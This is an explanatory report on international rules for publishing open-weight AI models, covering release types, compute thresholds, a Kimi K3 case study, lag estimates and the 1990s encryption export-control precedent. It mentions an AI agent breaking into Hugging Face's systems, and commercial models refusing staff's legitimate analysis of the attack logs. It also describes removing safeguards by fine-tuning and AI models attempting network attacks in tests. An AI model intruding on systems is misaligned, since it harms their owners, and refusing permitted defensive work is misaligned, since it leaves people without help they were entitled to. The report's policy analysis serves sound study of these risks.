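# International rules on publishing, contributing to and owning open-weight AI models

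## What open-weight release is, and whom a rule could bind

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. More than half of the foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many applications) on the commercial market in 2025 were open-weight, according to *AI openness* by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Developers in the United States, China and France lead in making them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that the most advanced open-weight models trail the strongest proprietary ones by only several months.

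A developer who puts an open-weight model online gives it to people in nearly every country at once, but a government can usually enforce its laws only on its own territory. This is the main reason to consider international rules. Such a rule has to specify whom it binds, when it applies and what happens when someone breaks it, which is difficult when many people may have helped to make the model and many more have copied it.

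### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. A weight is the number that sets the strength of one connection. When someone types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, uses the weights to multiply and add them layer by layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

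Training is the search for useful values of the weights, which start out random. The training software has the network predict the next token in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a leading model, this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Yet the resulting file is small enough to fit on a portable hard drive, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, though the largest models need a server full of expensive chips.

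Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a hospital's radiology images. Developers also use it to make a model decline dangerous requests, and someone who holds the weights can use it again to undo that. Fine-tuning can be very cheap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on it for its V3 model. A derived model is one made by changing published weights, for example through further training or by merging two models. Its maker can publish it in turn.

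### From paid access to open download

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed model. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or an app. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, usually for a fee, and some developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way. In all these forms the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a customer.

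When a developer offers a model for download, users receive a copy of its files. A gated download is limited to applicants the developer approves, while an open-weight release is available to anyone. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, as the research collective EleutherAI did with its language model GPT-J.

Developers can also move along the scale in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while studying possible harms. Stability AI began in 2022 with a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Weights can also leak from gated releases. Solaiman considers gating a real but unreliable barrier, since an approved researcher can send the files to a colleague.

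Gated downloads are hard to write a rule for. Publishing weights means making them available to the public for download, so releasing them to fifty vetted laboratories is not publishing. But releasing them to everyone who fills in a form is hardly different from publishing, so a treaty would have to define which gated releases count.

### Open weights and open source

Companies often describe open-weight models as "open source", which is usually inaccurate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it, without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must provide the parameters under suitable terms, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data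 for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must still describe it in full.

Most open-weight releases fail this test because the developer does not publish the training code or the details of the data. Some, such as Meta's Llama models, also fail because their licences restrict use.

An exemption for "open-source AI", read strictly, would cover far fewer models than an exemption for open weights. There is little reason for a rule aimed at misuse to depend on whether data or code is released, because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) rejects a single scale from closed to open. It argues that policymakers should assess data, weights, code and documentation separately,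 since a developer can open any one of them and close the rest. A single scale is good enough for rules on publishing weights, but separate assessment fits better once a rule also covers people who contribute data or code.

### Claimed benefits and risks

Supporters of open-weight release claim benefits mainly for research, competition and independence from suppliers. Some research into the inner workings of models requires the weights, and outsiders who have them can check a developer's statements about safety. Start-ups can build on a model that they could not afford to train. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive data there, and keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws its service.

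The main risks are misuse and the inability to recall a model once it is released. People can remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer cannot see them, and the developer cannot retrieve the copies or make anyone install a corrected version. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself releases open models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident. They expect misuse of the very largest models to remain mostly with well-resourced groups, because these models are costly to run and modify. They leave out scenarios in which humans lose control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse.

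How much weight to give the risks of a release depends partly on what it is compared with. Many analysts consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. The OECD article warns that if each release becomes the baseline for the next, tolerance for harm can gradually increase without anyone deciding that it should.

### Six actors

A rule could address at least six kinds of actor. The last column of the table follows one invented model.

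| Actor | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Makes the weights available to the public for download | A company in France |
| Contributor | Supplies training, computing power, data, code or modifications that become part of a published model | A university in Canada that prepared training data |
| Owner | Has legal title to the model, or the power to decide on its release and licence | The French company's parent in the United States |
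| Possessor | Holds a copy of the weights, with or without legal title | An engineering firm in Brazil |
| Host | Stores weights for download or runs them for customers | A cloud company in Singapore |
| User | Puts the model to work, on its own copy or through a host | A clinic in Kenya that pays the cloud company per request |

If France orders the publisher to withdraw this model, the publisher can delete its own download page. But the Brazilian firm still has its copy, and the Singaporean company can go on selling access unless Singaporean law forbids it. This example is plausible because the OECD found that the hosting companies with the largest commercial offerings of open-weight models are in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. These countries only partly overlap with those of the leading developers.

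One organisation may fill several of the roles. Google and OpenAI both develop models and run them for customers, while Meta only develops them. Where the roles are separate, a government can regulate some much more easily than others. Few organisations publish advanced models, they usually announce themselves, and a rule can apply to them before anything irreversible happens. Owners can usually be identified too, though it is not settled whether others need a licence to use the weights freely. Large hosts are a natural target because they distribute so many models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, by mid-2025.

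Contributors are harder to bind. There may be thousands of them, and a person who supplies data or code often cannot know whether someone will later publish the result. European Union law deals with this by making one party responsible. When a consortium develops a model, that party is typically its coordinator, according to *EU AI Act unpacked 27* by the law firm Freshfields. Possessors and users are harder still to bind, because nobody keeps a list of them and they can run the model offline once they have the files.

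### Training compute

Many laws and draft treaties apply only to models above a certain size, and they usually measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s, with "per second", measures the speed of a chip.) The usual estimate for a language model is

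C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the network uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, which makes 4 more.

*EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, from the trade news site PPC Land, reproduces an example from the European Commission's guidance of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the Commission's figure.

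The word "active" is important because many large models divide their weights into groups and use only a few for each token. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, twenty times too much, and would wrongly place the model above a threshold of 10²⁵.

A foreign government can work out N from an open-weight model's published files, but for D it has to rely on the developer's word or on evidence about hardware. The Commission uses hardware evidence in another of its examples, estimating that a model trained for 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

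*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use training compute mainly because developers can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, but concedes that it is an imperfect measure. Better data, designs and algorithms raise a model's abilities without raising its compute, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

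The same gains make fixed compute thresholds less effective over time. In early 2025, that paper put 10²⁶ FLOP above the frontier, but as algorithms become more efficient, a later model can match the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with less compute and so stay below a threshold set at that level. There is also no agreement on the right number. Among the proposals for international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, the level above which training would be forbidden ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

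### Kinds of international rule

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, normally by ratification, so a country that wants to remain a haven for publishing open-weight models can stay out.

Customary law consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. It binds states even if they have not signed a treaty, but it tends to form slowly and is often vague. The most relevant part here is due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. A state wronged by another state's violation of international law may respond with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act (such as suspending a trade obligation) meant to make the violating state comply.

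The United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member, because Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out its decisions. A binding resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The three countries that lead in open-weight development all hold a veto.

A political declaration is not legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks only embarrassment. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration supporting open-source AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

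None of these instruments ordinarily binds a company or a programmer directly. International law places most of its duties on states. There are exceptions, such as the prosecution of individuals for war crimes, but no international body can inspect or fine an AI developer. A treaty on weights would therefore most likely oblige each member state to pass a law, which that state's regulators, prosecutors and courts would then apply. That law might create a criminal offence or an export control, which requires a licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad. Some export licences are automatic. The state grants them on application, so it learns of the transfer but rarely stops it.

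The strength of an international rule depends on the national laws behind it and on which states have joined. In the invented case above, a treaty that France and the United States had joined could stop the publisher and the owner before release. If someone released the weights anyway and Singapore had not joined, the cloud company there could legally host them.

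## Kimi K3: what a government can still do after weights are published

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and gave customers hosted access to it. It published the weights on 27 July. K3 was the largest open model in the world by parameter count, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Before the weights were published, a government could have kept them from the public with an order to one company, but afterwards it would have had to find every copy.

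### Eleven days in July

Moonshot had announced the release date in advance. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026), a countdown page on the model repository, listed the weights for release on 27 July, and 230 people were waiting for them with less than two days left.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the interval to test K3's hacking abilities and published joint results on 23 July. In the first test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working attack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it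 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

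The results came out four days before the weights, but the release did not depend on them. Neither institute can forbid a release, especially by a company in Beijing.

Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July, with a technical report and some of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download was 1.56 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already offering K3 that day on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) dates its trial service for K3 to 20 August, and Dell's hub on Hugging Face also carries Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page.

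The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, change and resell the model free of charge, with two commercial conditions. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The only term that bears on misuse requires users to obey the law. The licence for the previous generation, K2, was the permissive MIT licence with only the display rule added. Willison points out that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids "open source".

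An eleven-day gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights is unusual. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. The staged release of GPT-2 lasted 264 days from the announcement, while Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day of the announcement. A review that began with the public announcement would therefore have had no time in three of the five cases. A rule meant to work before publication has to require the developer to notify someone before the announcement.

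### Why control ends at publication

**Nobody can recall the copies.** The time it takes to copy a model depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

t = 8S / R

where t is the time in seconds, S is the file size in bytes and R is the speed in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. K3's file works out at about 4.5 bits per parameter. The table assumes that the connection runs at full speed throughout.

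| Model | File size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4 hours 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 1 hour 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3 hours 28 minutes | 21 minutes |

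A university or company with a fast internet connection could have downloaded K3 by the end of the working day. If a court had ordered Hugging Face the next morning to delete the files, that copy would have remained, and its holder could have uploaded it elsewhere. At least two other Hugging Face accounts have K3 pages that repeat Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description word for word.

**The developer gets no record when someone runs a private copy.** Moonshot can monitor customers of its hosted service, but requests to a private copy go only to the machine that holds it. Hugging Face may have a record of the first download, but not of copies people then make on portable drives.

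**Users can bypass the safeguards.** CAISI states in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist trick questions.

**Changed versions are hard to trace.** An exact copy is easy to recognise because software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, and identical files have the same fingerprint. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and fine-tuning changes many weights. An investigator who has both files can still compare the weights and may find similarities, but will have no file to compare if the maker of a derived model keeps it private or offers it only through a website. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, produces weights that need not resemble the original's. K3's licence does little to make tracing easier, because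 it requires people to keep Moonshot's copyright notice but not to tell Moonshot what they have changed or to register the result.

### What remains within reach

A government can still regulate companies on its own territory, which gives it some control over how a model as large as K3 is used. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups and uses 16 of them at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* description, but all of them have to be in memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, linked into one system. Few individuals have such equipment, so most people who use K3 will do so through a host. A state can require hosts within its borders to identify customers, watch for misuse or stop offering the model.

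A government could also use the licence, though this would give it less control. Large hosts need Moonshot's agreement, so a government with authority over Moonshot could press it to refuse. This would work abroad only if foreign courts upheld the licence, which is uncertain, and it would not restrict internal use.

Both forms of control weaken as models get smaller. DeepSeek published R1 along with six smaller models distilled from it, and the smallest needed far less equipment than R1. If someone distils K3 into a model that fits on one good computer, the hosts will lose most of their importance.

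A government's other option is to prepare for misuse. Two days before the K3 announcement, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect software flaws found with AI, check them and pass them to the organisations that have to fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws. Speed matters because attackers have the same tools. In a report that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for 29 October 2026, researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. They did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

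### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best closed models are ahead, their abilities indicate what will soon be available for download. Several groups have estimated the lead time by measuring how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score as a given open-weight model.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, the easiest within reach of a data analyst and the hardest requiring an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including the one on which the institutes later tested K3, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker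 evidence because it is based on fewer tests. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar figure in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI calculated in May that the lag on its index of general ability was shorter, averaging four months since January 2026.

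*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also looked at general ability, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. K3 had been 95 days behind when its weights came out.

| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
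|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General index | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Raschka | December | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Much of the difference comes from what each group measured. Open-weight models seem to be closer to closed models in general ability than in hacking, and on short tasks than on long ones. K3, for example, was about three months behind on Raschka's index, but on the V8 flaws it failed completely at the step that the best closed models completed about half the time.

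The measured lag also depends on whether a test's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because public questions end up in training data.

The lag also depends on the date on which it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it was compared with had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. All these figures use the release dates of closed models, but developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

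Rule-makers therefore have between three and seven months' notice, depending on the ability. That is enough time to repair some software but far too little to negotiate a treaty or, in most countries, to pass a law. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of K3, so K3 would probably have been superseded before the first vote on any law drafted in response to it. A rule can make use of the notice only if it is already in force and includes a trigger. For example, it could require all developers to test for a specific ability once any closed model has shown it.

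### Defences built in before release

Since users can undo refusals, some researchers have tried to make models that never learn the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They flagged suspect documents using a list of terms, then used a trained filter to select which of those to remove.

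The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological threats, and about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. This was a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training, which had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

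The experiment is good evidence that filtering training data makes misuse harder, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the question, as a search tool would. K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to infer more of the missing information. Filtering is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses without much loss, while the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the same as the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

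Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to see how capable a hostile user could make it. Such testing does not directly prevent misuse, but the developer learns what the model could do once its safeguards are removed, and a regulator could ask for the results.

A duty to test a model can take effect between training and publication, but a duty to filter training data has to apply before training begins, which for a leading model is months earlier. Outsiders also cannot easily check that the data was filtered unless the developer discloses it.

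### Who withholding delays

All this assumes that keeping weights unpublished makes the world safer. Commey uses a mathematical model to question that assumption, arguing that withholding weights delays only people who can't get a similar AI model another way. A foreign intelligence agency may steal the weights, distil a hosted model or use another country's release, while a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer has fewer options, so withholding may delay defenders more than attackers.

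The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers and defenders. It compares four policies:

- controlled access, with the weights kept private
- early access for selected defenders, followed by publication
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

Under controlled access, each of the first and last groups finds a substitute at a random time. The rate λ determines how soon, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The capability that immediate publication adds for a group, measured t years later, is

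ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the probability that it would still be without a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds more for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly.

Under the baseline values, sophisticated adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year (t = 1), and defenders have a 50% chance. Commey sets the model's usefulness, q, at 1.10 for the adversaries and 0.95 for the defenders. Publication therefore adds about 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders, a small advantage for defence. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get a substitute, so they receive nearly the whole benefit of the model. The result also reverses easily. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and the model is equally useful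 to both, publication adds 0.82 for the adversaries and only 0.22 for the defenders.

To rank the policies, Commey adds the general benefits of access, the harm done by opportunists and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. With the baseline values, early access for defenders ranks first, narrowly ahead of publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose to examine, not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges of values, controlled access is best in 32.3%, almost level with publication with safeguards at 33.4%.

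The model also gives the probability that a typical selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' rate and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. If Moonshot had given K3 to selected defenders on 16 July, they would have had an eleven-day head start, and the probability would have been about 7%. It rises to 42% with a head start of three months and 60% with six.

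The argument matters most for unilateral restraint, where one company or country withholds a model while others publish. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, Commey reasons, withholding takes nothing away from it and may leave defenders without a tool. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 of its recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code, so they finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is only one case, and a commercial provider could have solved the same problem by clearing the staff for emergency access.

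Commey's conclusion about unilateral restraint follows from the assumptions, but some of them fit K3 badly. Commey assumes that a substitute is either adequate or absent. K3 was adequate for many purposes, but the joint British and American test found it far behind in developing attacks, so a company that withheld a stronger model in July still kept some capability from attackers. The main calculations also assume that everyone can use published weights immediately, but a state agency can obtain 64 accelerators much sooner than a volunteer can. When Commey allows for such delays, immediate publication with safeguards beats early access only if defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

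A further assumption is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when the substitute is another open-weight release, both can download it on the same day. The larger the share of adversaries' substitutes that comes from foreign releases, the less withholding favours adversaries over defenders.

Finally, the model treats the rates as fixed, but an international agreement would be intended to change them. Suppose foreign open-weight releases contribute 0.60 to each group's rate, a figure invented for this example. An agreement that ended such releases would cut the adversaries' rate from 0.95 to 0.35 and lengthen their average wait from about one year to nearly three. It would also cut the defenders' rate from 0.70 to 0.10 and lengthen their average wait to ten years. Coordinated restraint could therefore achieve the delay that unilateral restraint cannot, but it would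 delay defenders even more unless the agreement also gave them access another way.

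## Encryption software: export control of code that anyone can download

The closest precedent for a rule against publishing weights is the United States' attempt in the 1990s to keep encryption software from going abroad. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their communications from US intelligence, so they put it under the export rules for weapons.

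### Licences for publishing code

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years but closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges, by which time PGP was in use around the world.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code (the text of a program as a programmer writes it) and in plain English instructions. Bernstein asked the State Department for permission before publishing, and it replied that publishing any of the three required a licence. Bernstein sued in February 1995, and in June the department decided that the paper did not need a licence after all.

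In December 1996 President Clinton moved control over exports of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described the new rules in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Putting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Commerce exempted other publicly available software from its controls, but not encryption software. Officials reviewed export license applications case by case. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

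The rules covered source code on a floppy disk but not the same code on paper, so PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book. Volunteers abroad scanned the book and turned it back into a working program.

### Bernstein and Junger

Bernstein argued that the rules violated the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. American courts accept such a restraint only with strict safeguards, including a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge, both of which these rules lacked. The dissenting judge objected that most people want encryption code to encrypt messages, and very few want to discuss it.

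The majority ruled narrowly and expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes directly. Like object code, weights are unreadable to people, so the ruling would not have settled whether publishing them is speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a course website. Commerce officials decided that four of the five programs he submitted fell under the encryption controls, although he could freely export a printed book chapter containing such code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the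 restriction would reduce it directly. If courts applied this test to model weights, capability measurements like those the British and American institutes made for Kimi K3 would be useful evidence.

Neither case produced a final decision on licensing. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the rules while both were pending, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the lower court to consider the new version. The Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn its Bernstein opinion to rehear the case before a larger panel. It also sent the case back, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Camp's *Code as Speech* notes that a third challenge, Karn v. US Department of State, went back to a lower court for the same reason. At a 2002 hearing in Bernstein's case, a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several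 parts of the rules against his kind of work, and the judge dismissed the case in July 2003. A 2003 blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, accuses the government of easing the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down.

The relaxed rules replaced the licence for publicly available source code with a notice. According to the technology news site LWN, publishers no longer needed a licence for every viewer but had to send the material to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A web address was enough, and they could send it at the moment of publication. Since 2021 the notice requirement has covered only code that uses non-standard cryptography.

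### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its public-domain notes

Export controls work poorly if a buyer can get the same item from another country, so governments coordinate them. During the Cold War the United States and its allies did this through CoCom, a committee that kept military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, dates from 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

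The Arrangement is much looser than CoCom was. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, explains that members agree on common control lists and exchange information about exports, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. The Arrangement has no inspectorate and no penalty for a member that approves every sale. Only a company's own government can punish it for breaking the rules.

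The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and most EU countries. The members do not include China, one of the three leading countries in open-weight development, or Singapore, one of the three countries that host the largest commercial offerings of open-weight models.

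Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempt most of what people publish openly. The General Software Note exempts software that is "in the public domain" from control, and the General Technology Note does the same for technology, meaning technical information. The list defines "in the public domain" as "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so copyrighted software can qualify, even though in copyright law a public-domain work has no owner. The GNU Project, which develops free software, once feared that a revision of the list would restrict such software, but concluded from the text that the exemption still applied.

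One reason for the exemption is practical. When members consider adding an item to the list, one criterion is whether they can control its export effectively. Privacy International's *Open-source software* points out that such control is inherently difficult for free software.

### What the members would have to change

To cover published weights, the members would have to make at least four changes:

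1. **Add an entry for weights.** The 2022 list has none, and weights fit its existing terms badly. It defines a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program uses. It controls technology only if it is needed for a listed item. A new entry would have to name weights and say which ones it covers, perhaps with a training compute threshold.
2. **Limit the public-domain exemption.** Otherwise the notes would release the weights as soon as someone published them. The members could add an exception for weights to both notes. The software note already has an exception of this kind, because its separate exemption for mass-market software does not apply to information-security products. Narrowing the definition of "in the public domain" would be riskier, since the Munitions List uses the same definition.
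3. **Treat the first upload as an export.** A publisher could otherwise argue that the upload itself puts the weights in the public domain, so that no controlled export ever takes place. The United States closed this gap for encryption by counting a web posting as an export. Each member would need a similar provision in its own law.
4. **Decide which derived models count.** If any change to the weights removed them from the entry, a few minutes of fine-tuning would defeat it. If every derived model counted, thousands of hobbyists would need licences.

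Some gated releases would need only the first change. If a developer sends weights to approved applicants and forbids them to pass the weights on, the weights are not "in the public domain" and the notes do not exempt them from control. K3's status is less clear, because large companies that sell access to it need Moonshot's agreement. A court would have to decide whether this requirement is a restriction on dissemination or an ordinary use of copyright.

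Even with all four changes, each member could still grant every application. A country that wants to support its open-weight developers could make the licence automatic.

### Who could block the changes

The members take all decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Russia has used this power since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that a Russian veto kept several items off the list. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, noted that the other members cannot easily remove Russia because it would have to agree to its own expulsion. The United States or France could also block a change to protect its own developers. China has no vote, and the list would not bind it.

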